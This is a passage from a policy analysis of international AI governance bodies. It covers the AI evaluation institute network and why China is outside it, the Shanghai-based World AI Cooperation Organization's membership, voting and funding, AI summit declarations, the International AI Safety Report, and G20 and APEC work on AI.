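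The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems to apply mainly to its reports on particular AI systems, which members of Congress asked about in August. Other work continued in October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the centre worked with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency to write voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it also helped the company Scale AI develop a set of 600 chemistry questions. But foreign institutes would most like an American partner to give them test results on leading models, and a member that withholds those results from its own public is unlikely to share them freely with other members.

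### Was dropping "safety" the price of American membership?

The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it changed its name and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name change to the network's long-term priorities and the speed of AI development.

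The other members may have agreed to the network's new name to accommodate Washington. CAISI, the American institute, had dropped the word "safety" from its own name six months earlier, and it hosted the San Diego meeting where the members settled the new name. NIST says that the United States takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A network devoted to measurement fits that aim better than one with the Biden administration's term "safety" in its name.

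But there are good reasons to doubt that this was a condition. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, four months before the American change, according to BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*. The Trump administration was also less hostile to the word than its later choice implies. In May 2025 it planned to call the American office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The institutes of Singapore and Canada still have "safety" in their names.

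American preferences probably made the new name more attractive, but no public statement shows that Washington threatened to leave over the old one. Minutes of the San Diego meeting could show whether it did. The order on "super intelligence" is another test because the network still had "AI" in its title when it published its guidance in July 2026. If the United States stays without demanding another change, the name was probably never decisive.

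### Why China is outside

The official announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 name the members but don't explain how a country joins or who issues invitations. They also don't mention an invitation to China or a Chinese application, so they don't establish that the members rejected China or that China turned them down.

Guey and colleagues classed the network as requiring shared values. The OECD and the G7 also leave China out. But the network can't strictly require liberal democracy, because Singapore is a member and one party has governed it since independence. Close relations with the founding members may matter more.

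China also had no obvious institute to represent it when the network began. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared three months later, around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes.

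As a counterpart, the association could put foreign testers in touch with several Chinese groups at once, organise joint tests and pass on warnings. It is less clear whether it could make commitments for the Chinese government or get unreleased models from Chinese developers. The Australian account of the 2025 tests describes the participants as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so the other members might ask for proof of an official mandate.

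A state institute might meet that condition more easily. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that a research centre under China's industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts to build a national benchmark. It will cover 31 risks and measure qualities such as privacy protection, fairness and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. The benchmark overlaps somewhat with the network's work, but less with CAISI's focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. CAICT has also shown interest in working with foreigners. In July 2026 it launched an initiative in Geneva that asked organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks.

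### The case for admitting China

Common methods would make test results from the two leading AI countries easier to compare. If a Chinese tester reports that a model is safe and an American tester disagrees, governments need to know whether the model behaved differently or the testers used different tests, which is the kind of question the network was set up to resolve.

The network's guidance is public, so China can follow it without joining. Membership would give China a say in the next guidance document and let Chinese testers compare their logs with those of other institutes, but these benefits are smaller than they first appear.

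Early warning might be worth more, because an institute that found a Chinese model giving useful help with a cyberattack could tell the others before criminals noticed. But foreign testers don't need China's help to test open-weight models. CAISI, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Chinese cooperation would help most with unreleased models, which developers and governments will be most reluctant to discuss.

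An early-warning system would also be new work for the network. Its published activities are joint tests and guidance, and they include no procedure for sending urgent alerts. The American incident practices of October 2026 recommend notifying government, but a report to the US government would not automatically reach the British or Singaporean governments, let alone China's.

### Objections, and some replies

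If testers find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin, an attacker could use the same prompt, and the risk grows with the number of people who see it. Private test questions can also leak, which would spoil the test. These risks are a strong reason to keep some material from China, but they also apply to the present members, several of which have AI companies of their own.

Restricting what members share would reduce the risk. The Canadian institute set out an approach in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian ministry ISED. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators would explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold dangerous data and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Chinese participants could work under the same rule. The members still consider what to share an open question, so admitting China before they settle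 it would be risky.

The institutes' links with security agencies are a harder problem to solve. CAISI's mandate includes coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and a Chinese state institute could have similar ties. Each side would have grounds to suspect that the other was asking questions to learn what its testers knew. The network could keep classified work out of its meetings, but a careful observer might still learn something from the subjects the other side avoided.

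CAISI's job also includes evaluating Chinese models. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reporting security weaknesses and a lag behind American models. China might object to joining a network with an institute that has orders to look for "malign foreign influence" in Chinese products, but shared methods would help settle disputes over evaluations. If Chinese testers thought CAISI had chosen unfair prompts, they could rerun the evaluation and publish the difference. They can already do that with open models, but they would have better evidence if both sides exchanged logs.

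American politics may be the biggest obstacle to admitting China. Washington says it participates to counter authoritarian influence, so China's admission would undermine its stated reason for belonging. In October 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill on protecting AI models that would exclude companies based in China from NIST's consultations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill had only gone to committee, but it suggests a similar reluctance to include China. If China's entry caused the United States to leave, the network would lose the one member whose institute has evaluation agreements with five leading American developers. China would have to contribute a great deal to make up for that, and it has not said it would provide access to any unreleased models.

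### Observer status and harmless tests

China could take part in the network without full membership. Industry and civil society groups joined the network's members in Seoul in July 2026, during a large machine-learning conference. Chinese researchers could attend similar open sessions as observers without seeing confidential results. The network has published no rules for observers, so the members would have to write some. Beijing might also resent a lesser status, because it insists on equal treatment. The members could offset this by sending their own observers to CAICT's evaluation project.

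A joint test on harmless tasks would be more useful than admitting China as an observer. The institutes could give one American and one Chinese open-weight model the same public mathematics questions in English and Mandarin. Each institute would record its method beforehand, run the test several times and keep full logs. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the institutes would exchange logs and look for the cause. The test would reveal nothing about weapons, and neither government would have to persuade a company to hand over an unreleased model.

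Agreement on mathematics would show whether the Chinese participants could share logs promptly and whether both sides would accept an embarrassing result. It would not prove that the institutes could cooperate on cyberattacks, where each side has reasons to hide its best methods. The next round could test how well models protect personal data in the two languages, a subject that both the network and the Chinese ministry's research centre already work on. Even with China's consent, the tests would link the two powers only if the United States also ran them, and it took no part in those of February and July 2025.

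## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

China founded WAICO and the United States has stayed out, whereas the institute network lacks China. WAICO is open to any state, and its main work is helping countries obtain and use AI.

### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping took the proposal to the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026, Guey and colleagues found that WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose but still no specified institutional mechanisms.

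The founding agreement followed on 16 July. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Eight more countries signed two weeks later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists all 37:

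| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
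| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 country or European Union member is on the list, and neither is India, although it belongs to BRICS with China, Russia and Brazil. Many governments came to Shanghai without signing. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister spoke there, but Thailand did not sign.

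SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries hold nearly half of the world's territory and population. More than a third of those people live in China. The group's share of the world's counted computing power is much smaller, consisting of China's 15% and some part of the 10% located outside China and the United States.

EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China counted 38 founding members by November. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, had told his country's Senate that about 50 states had joined, according to SANA's *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين*. China's figure is safer to use because China is the depositary, the government that keeps the signed documents.

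### Membership, votes and money

Under Article 15, three states must ratify the agreement (formally consent to be bound by it), not just sign it, before it takes effect. China's legislature approved the agreement in early November. The Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. A third approval is unconfirmed. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. It is therefore unclear whether WAICO legally existed in early December.

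Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article. Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council, in which every member sits, has to approve each application. A member can leave with a year's notice.

The Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can meet only if two-thirds of the members are present. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. Magliveras worries about the early months. With only three members, he writes, a meeting of two could take a decision on one vote, and with 29 members, 13 votes would be enough. Both figures are one too low if everyone present votes, because a meeting of two would need two votes and a meeting of 20, the minimum for 29 members, would need 14. His figures would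 be right if one member present abstained and abstentions did not count as votes.

If all 38 founders ratify, a meeting will need 26 members, and 18 votes will carry a decision if only 26 attend. China would have no veto at such a meeting and would need eight other members to help it block a proposal. Beijing usually asks for consensus in international AI governance, so accepting majority voting here is a real concession, though it risks little in a body made up largely of its partners.

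Members will pay annual contributions based on their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can also earn money from joint projects. China or its companies could therefore contribute far more than China's assessed share.

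Several details that would show how WAICO will work are not yet public, including the size of its budget, what each member owes, the rules of procedure and who will head the Secretariat. The agreement leaves most of this to the Council, which Dar expected to hold its first meeting in mid-December. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes an earlier gathering in Beijing as WAICO's first summit, but if Dar's date is right, that was probably a preparatory meeting.

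Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- matching members that want AI technology with members that can supply it
- building skills and capacity
- coordinating national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- cooperating on research and open-source software
- promoting global governance and "convergence" with the UN's work
- working with other international organisations

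The agreement also names risk among WAICO's purposes, but none of the six functions involves testing models, collecting incident reports or inspecting data centres. Of the four jobs of a central AI body, only standard-setting is clearly among WAICO's tasks. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. This is speculative, since the Council has yet to adopt its own rules, and states that joined for training would have good reason to vote against binding principles.

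### Open doors and shared values

To find out whether WAICO would fill a gap among existing institutions, Guey and colleagues scored each of their fifteen bodies and instruments 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven principles. The orientation index adds the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts those for rights and safety, so it can run from −2 to +3. A separate scale for breadth runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for universal membership. The table includes the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of mostly rich countries launched in 2020 to promote AI in line with human rights and democratic values, and the OECD's AI Principles, a 2019 recommendation to governments.

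| Body or instrument | Entry | Breadth | Orientation | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and panel | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| GPAI | Shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Institute network | Shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |

On these scores, bodies that ask for shared values lean towards rights and safety, while instruments that emphasize sovereignty and development but are not led by China are limited to a region or a group of states. The BRICS statement on AI, for example, has the same orientation as WAICO but covers only BRICS. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established body combines membership open to every state, no test of values, and an agenda that puts development first. Only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese declaration it builds on fall in that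 corner of their chart.

The gap is narrower than the chart suggests. The 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, is open to every state and gets the top score for development. The study describes it as near the centre, with an orientation of +1.0. The study counts China's 2023 declaration, which scores +1.5, as occupying the empty corner, although only half a point on one principle separates the two. It also places GPAI and the institute network firmly in the rights-and-safety group, although their score of −1.0 is as far from zero as UNESCO's.

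The orientation score is a poor measure of WAICO's attitude to safety. A body could score +2 with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety and none for rights, or with marks for only two of the first three and none for safety. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently, and they did not test whether independent coders would agree.

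In June, when WAICO was still a proposal, the study gave it 1 out of 5 for formal structure because it had no charter, voting rules or budget arrangements. The agreement signed in July contains all of these, along with a secretariat and a definition of membership, so the same coders could now give it as many as five points. That would put WAICO level with the EU's AI Act and above the institute network, even though the network has actually tested models, so formal structure is evidently a poor guide to what a body can do.

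Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would come mainly from developing countries, and most of the countries that signed are developing. They also predicted that there would be no political condition for entry, and Article 10 contains none. Finally, they expected few WAICO members to belong to GPAI as well. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, though Brazil is one of WAICO's largest members.

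Open membership suits an organisation that requires little of its members. A state can join a training programme whatever its political system, and its presence does no harm if it turns out to be unreliable. A body that handled dangerous test results or relied on honest declarations would need to trust its members more. Requiring shared democratic values is a rough way to establish that trust, and it would exclude China. Requiring good conduct, such as a record of reporting incidents, could establish the same trust without excluding China. WAICO has neither requirement, so it would probably need to create a smaller group of members to take on sensitive safety work.

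### Members of both camps

Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the network of AI safety institutes. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement a month later. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists no Georgian ratification.

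A simple explanation for such countries' membership is that they want benefits from both sides, though they might also carry ideas or information between the two. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global. He also called for AI governance to cover the whole supply chain, starting with semiconductors, which is close to the subject of Pax Silica.

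Kazakhstan would nevertheless have trouble passing on much valuable information. The most useful information in Pax Silica concerns where advanced chips come from and where they go, and American officials are unlikely to want it to reach Shanghai. They may tell Kazakhstan less because it also belongs to the Shanghai organization. Kazakhstan could still be useful as a host for informal meetings, since both groups have accepted it as a member.

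Kenya has a better chance because the network's most useful product, its guidance of July 2026, is published and free for anyone to use. Kenyan testers took part in the network's joint exercises in 2025, and Kenya could propose the guidance as a starting point when WAICO begins to coordinate technical standards. If the Council agreed, testers in China and the United States would record model versions, keep logs and report uncertainty in the same way, without either country joining the other's organisation or anyone having to share secrets.

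The plan could fail. Kenya might not have the staff to argue for it in a Council with dozens of members, and Chinese organisations will have their own drafts. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce genuine pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The guidance also omits tests of dangerous abilities, so a common method would start with less sensitive questions. It would still be the first technical link between the two groups, and a Kenyan proposal in a WAICO working group would suggest that dual members do more than collect benefits.

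### A service, a rival or a display

Beijing presents WAICO as a service to poorer countries. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi describes it as an answer to the call of the global South. The need is real, since the Western bodies in the coding study paid little attention to the gap between rich and poor countries. Hun Manet, the prime minister of Cambodia, a WAICO member, asked in Shanghai for broader access to advanced models and computing power.

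China's offers so far are modest. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and gave 30 countries the promise of access to a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. If the training places were shared equally among the 134 countries in the UN's developing-country bloc, each would get seven or eight a year. China could also keep these promises without WAICO. Xi plans to set up cooperation centres with ASEAN, the African Union and other existing groups. WAICO would be useful as a service if it gave members something they could not get directly from Beijing, such as training from Brazil or computing power paid for by several governments together.

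Others see WAICO as a rival to American institutions. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that it can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. The timing fits, but the comparison is loose, because Washington chose Pax Silica's members to secure supplies, while WAICO admits almost anyone and mainly promotes the use of AI. They compete most directly over whose technology developing countries buy. WAICO's role in matching supply with demand could make it a sales channel for Chinese companies, which have more to sell than those of most other members.

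Guey and colleagues think WAICO most resembles a coordination group for the global South, or "a caucus with an address". Its members would agree on a position in Shanghai and argue for it elsewhere. This is the most convincing account of the agreement, because a caucus needs little money and no access to frontier models. But the members may not agree, since Indonesia and Brazil have their own ambitions in AI and no obvious reason to let China speak for them.

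The most sceptical reading is that WAICO is mostly for show. China obtained a ceremony with the UN Secretary-General, a headquarters in Shanghai and a headline about a first for mankind, while the agreement obliges members to do little beyond paying their contributions. Magliveras does not go this far, but he warns that WAICO's future would be in doubt if few states ratified. China's quick approval and its continuing search for members are some evidence against the sceptical reading. A published budget would be much stronger evidence, particularly if it paid for staff from several countries and projects whose results outsiders could check.

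### Inside the UN's orbit, outside its system

China says WAICO will help the UN. The agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of the organisation's stated priorities is to support the Global Digital Compact, which led to the Panel and the Dialogue. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua.

WAICO is nevertheless an independent organisation outside the UN system. The General Assembly does not set its budget, choose its leaders or approve its standards, and the Secretary-General's attendance at a ceremony does not commit UN members to anything. An independent organisation can support the UN, so China's claim is compatible with WAICO's legal position, but WAICO decides for itself what that support involves.

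The agreement uses the word "convergence" without specifying which side would change its position. WAICO could adapt its rules to positions that emerge from the Global Dialogue, or its members could agree on standards first and ask the UN to adopt them. Magliveras expects something like the second, suggesting that WAICO's rules could become a cornerstone of any legal instrument the UN Panel drafted, though drafting one would go far beyond the Panel's present mandate.

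WAICO's members hold 38 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, about a fifth, which is too few to pass a resolution but enough to matter in a negotiation. They would support China's claim if they worked to keep the Panel and the Dialogue when both come up for renewal in 2027–28, and gave them data. The claim would look much weaker if they let the two UN bodies lapse and sent their officials to Shanghai instead.

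### Could Washington join?

China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, publicly invited Washington to join WAICO shortly before the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. President Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed globalist regulation. He was not answering the invitation directly, but his remark gave little reason to expect that the United States would join.

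WAICO avoids several things that Washington dislikes. It has no inspectors and does not slow development, and it promotes the adoption of AI, as American diplomats do. The American objection would therefore be mostly to the organisation itself and China's place in it.

The United States would have one vote and no veto. Like China, it would need eight other members to block a decision at the smallest valid meeting, but it would have far more trouble finding them. A rule that standards apply only to members that accept them would remove most of the risk of being outvoted. Matching buyers and sellers is a harder problem, because the members include Russia, Iran and Cuba, which are under American sanctions. American officials would probably insist on an exemption for sanctions and export controls, which China regards as unilateral coercion.

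American delegates would also have to put up with hostile speeches. At the Beijing meeting an Iranian diplomat, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, said that American and Israeli use of AI in war had led to the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Military AI is outside WAICO's remit, but delegates can still raise it in speeches. The United States hears similar accusations at the UN and still attends, so the speeches alone would not determine whether it takes part in WAICO.

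Even a reformed WAICO might offer Washington too little to make it join. American companies can already sell to most of the members, and joining would strengthen an institution that brings China prestige. The United States stayed out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another organisation that China founded, although many American allies joined. Observer status, which the Council can grant to any state, would be a smaller step. American officials could follow the work on standards without accepting the agreement. That would suit the White House plan's aim of countering Chinese influence in international bodies, although the plan was written with older organisations in mind.

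In October China also invited the European Commission to join, according to a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur relayed in Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. Since the agreement refers to states, the Commission itself might be eligible only as an observer. Magliveras expects the EU to stay away because it has its own AI Act. The EU's membership of Pax Silica and its doubts about Chinese standards are probably greater obstacles, since a domestic law does not prevent a government from joining a training and standards body.

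American absence does little harm to most of what WAICO proposes. Teachers from China and elsewhere can run the courses, and members can download Chinese open models. A shortage of money or trainers would hold this work back sooner. Computing power is the exception, because American companies design most advanced chips and the US government controls their export. A poor country might train engineers through WAICO and still need an American licence to equip a data centre.

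American absence would hurt work on standards somewhat more. Members that buy both American and Chinese products need those products to work together, but American companies could ignore a specification written in Shanghai unless large markets made it a condition of sale. American absence matters most for the risks of frontier AI, because WAICO could publish safety advice and ask Chinese developers to follow it but would have no influence over the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

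## Forums to which both already belong

The United States and China both attend the AI summits and belong to several older organisations. A central body built on one of these forums would not have to recruit either country first. It would still need them to agree on something useful, and so far they have agreed on few texts.

### Five texts from four summits

Since 2023 governments have held a series of AI summits, each with a different host. The table covers five texts from these summits. Only the first and the last had the support of both the United States and China.

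| Text | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
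| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes |

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to adopt domestic policies that took account of them.

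These promises left each government free to do very little. Countries could classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, and would cooperate on codes of conduct "where appropriate". The participants encouraged developers to be open about how they measured dangerous capabilities, but did not specify what to disclose or to whom. They set no threshold for danger and created no monitoring body. It is hard to know how much of this vagueness was meant to satisfy the United States or China, since many of the other countries would also have resisted firm duties.

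China was only a partial member of the group even then. Britain did not list it among the "like-minded" participants on the second day, and China's delegate was missing from the official photograph. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Beijing later said its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had attended that day's ministerial meeting after all.

The division was clearer in Seoul six months later. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The leaders met separately and adopted a declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, that called for protecting "democratic values". The Bletchley participants had mentioned human rights but not democratic values. In an annex to the Seoul declaration, published by the UK government (2024), ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and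 the network of safety institutes grew out of this promise. China's absence from the network therefore began with a session to which it was not invited, so it had no chance to accept or refuse.

China did have a chance to adopt the statement from the ministers' meeting. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as main participants, and China is the only one that did not adopt the statement. The statement was more specific than the Bletchley text. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its supporters would work on common guidelines for testing and on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help build biological or chemical weapons. China may have objected to those plans,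 or disliked being asked to endorse the second half of a summit after missing the first.

The two powers switched positions in Paris, where China signed the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the United States and Britain did not. Axios (2025) reported that Vice President Vance told the summit the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But safety was a minor theme of the Paris text. The signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to reliable information, but they gave far more space to development, work, energy and access. They also supported gender equality, opposed concentrated markets and reaffirmed their commitment to create the UN Dialogue and Panel. Any of these passages could have deterred Washington from signing. The headline of Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* called the text a treaty,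 but signing it created no legal duty.

A year later the same American administration endorsed the New Delhi text, so the differences between the two texts suggest what it objects to. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not mention the UN, human rights or gender equality, and does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "governance". "Voluntary" appears ten times. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, could therefore reject global governance of AI at the summit while his government supported the declaration. The comparison is imperfect because the host had also changed, and Washington may have wanted to please India.

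China also made a concession in New Delhi. It usually asks for a central UN role, which the Paris signatories had supported, but it endorsed a text that refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". In return, both powers got an explicit reference to national sovereignty. Beijing is evidently flexible about the UN's role when a document has little practical effect.

The compromise was in place before the delegates arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text issued nine days later.

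Countries discuss military AI at separate summits. At the one in Seoul in September 2024, the United States supported a declaration that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, and China declined to sign. The declaration was non-binding, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), so a lack of legal force was not enough to persuade China to sign.

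Of the four jobs of a central body, the AI summits are best suited to commissioning scientific assessments. They could also spread testing methods. The New Delhi participants recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may adapt. But the summits have no permanent staff to run tests, receive incident reports or inspect anything. The country that volunteers to host each summit also chooses its theme, so a ten-year programme of work could hardly depend on the summits. Bletchley hosted an AI Safety Summit, Paris an AI Action Summit and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit.

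### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting product of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report. It began as a two-part study of frontier AI, for which the summit set up an expert advisory panel, and an interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN Panel.

Governments have a limited role in the International AI Safety Report. Each nominates one person to the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contribute, and the independent experts, led by the chair, have full discretion over the content (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A government can therefore comment on a draft but cannot remove a finding. When the UK government published the names of the first panel's members, it explained that they were also expected to promote the findings in their own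 countries.

China has taken part from early on. Its nominee to the first panel was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also contributed to the 2026 edition. The state-run China Daily counted China among the countries that nominated or supported the experts. Beijing gives up little by taking part, since the experts have no power to demand data from Chinese companies.

The United States has moved away from the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) lists China but not the United States among the governments behind its panel. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier versions and then declined to back the final one. It is unclear whether they disliked the content or were retreating from international commitments.

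Moving the UN Panel's work to a different organisation would probably not be enough to win American approval. American officials have often said that the UN is the wrong place to manage AI, which suggests that they might accept a science body somewhere else. But Washington withheld its support from the Safety Report, which is such a body. Britain started it, no UN assembly controls it, and its writers issue no orders.

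The Safety Report appeared anyway, as did the UN Panel's report. In the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants noticed that the two cover many of the same risks, including disruption to work and biological threats. Merging them would save effort, but if they stay separate, the Safety Report could continue even if the General Assembly lets the UN Panel lapse after its three-year mandate.

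### The G20 and APEC

The United States holds the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies. On 2 September the group's innovation ministers issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies, with China taking part. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), the ministers agreed on pro-innovation policy, workforce development, intellectual property, standards and investment in AI supply chains.

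The newspaper published this in an opinion piece that presents the statement as the start of Trump's answer to WAICO, which is a strange way to describe a text that China joined. China's participation more naturally suggests that Beijing can support an American agenda focused on growth, just as Washington supported a Chinese-led UN resolution on capacity-building in 2024.

Some of the ministers' topics include matters that the US and China dispute. For American officials, intellectual property includes distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* describes distillation by Chinese companies and American chip controls as two of the most contentious AI issues between the countries. Ministers can favour both property rights and supply-chain investment without deciding whether a Chinese company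 may copy an American model or buy an American chip. The newspaper does not list testing for dangerous abilities or reporting of incidents among the subjects.

The G20 works by consensus and has no treaty or permanent secretariat, so the country that chairs it largely sets the agenda. When the United States took over as chair, it announced three themes for the year: fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy supply chains, and new technologies. These themes leave room to discuss AI, but little room to propose a new inspectorate. Leaders are due to meet in Florida in mid-December.

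Of the four jobs, the G20 is best placed to take on incident reporting, at least in finance. It founded the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and includes American and Chinese authorities. In 2025 the board published a common format for financial firms to report operational failures such as cyberattacks. Regulators could add a field for failures caused by AI. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise named reporting systemic risks in finance as a possible area for US–Chinese cooperation. Reporting through this format would miss most accidents outside finance, including those inside AI companies, but it would build on reports that regulators already collect.

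APEC has 21 member economies around the Pacific. Its leaders adopted a non-binding AI initiative at Gyeongju, South Korea, in 2025. Regan, in *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*, reports that Trump left the country before the leaders met and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his place. Xi used the same meeting to promote WAICO, which suggests that he did not think APEC was enough for what China wanted.

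In November 2026 all 21 APEC economies adopted the Shenzhen Outlook. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes it as a four-year roadmap whose subjects include AI governance, within a "voluntary, non-binding, and consensus-based framework". But its detailed plans cover digital tools for health care and small businesses, retraining for workers, consumer privacy, online scams and data breaches. Trump spoke against globalist regulation of AI at the same summit, and he could adopt the Outlook without contradicting himself because it imposes no binding rules.

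China's programme as APEC host earlier in the year had a similar emphasis. Tanner and colleagues list six high-level events and workshops on digital technology planned for late July, with themes such as AI literacy, data for growth and industrial change. None was devoted to testing frontier models or responding to accidents.

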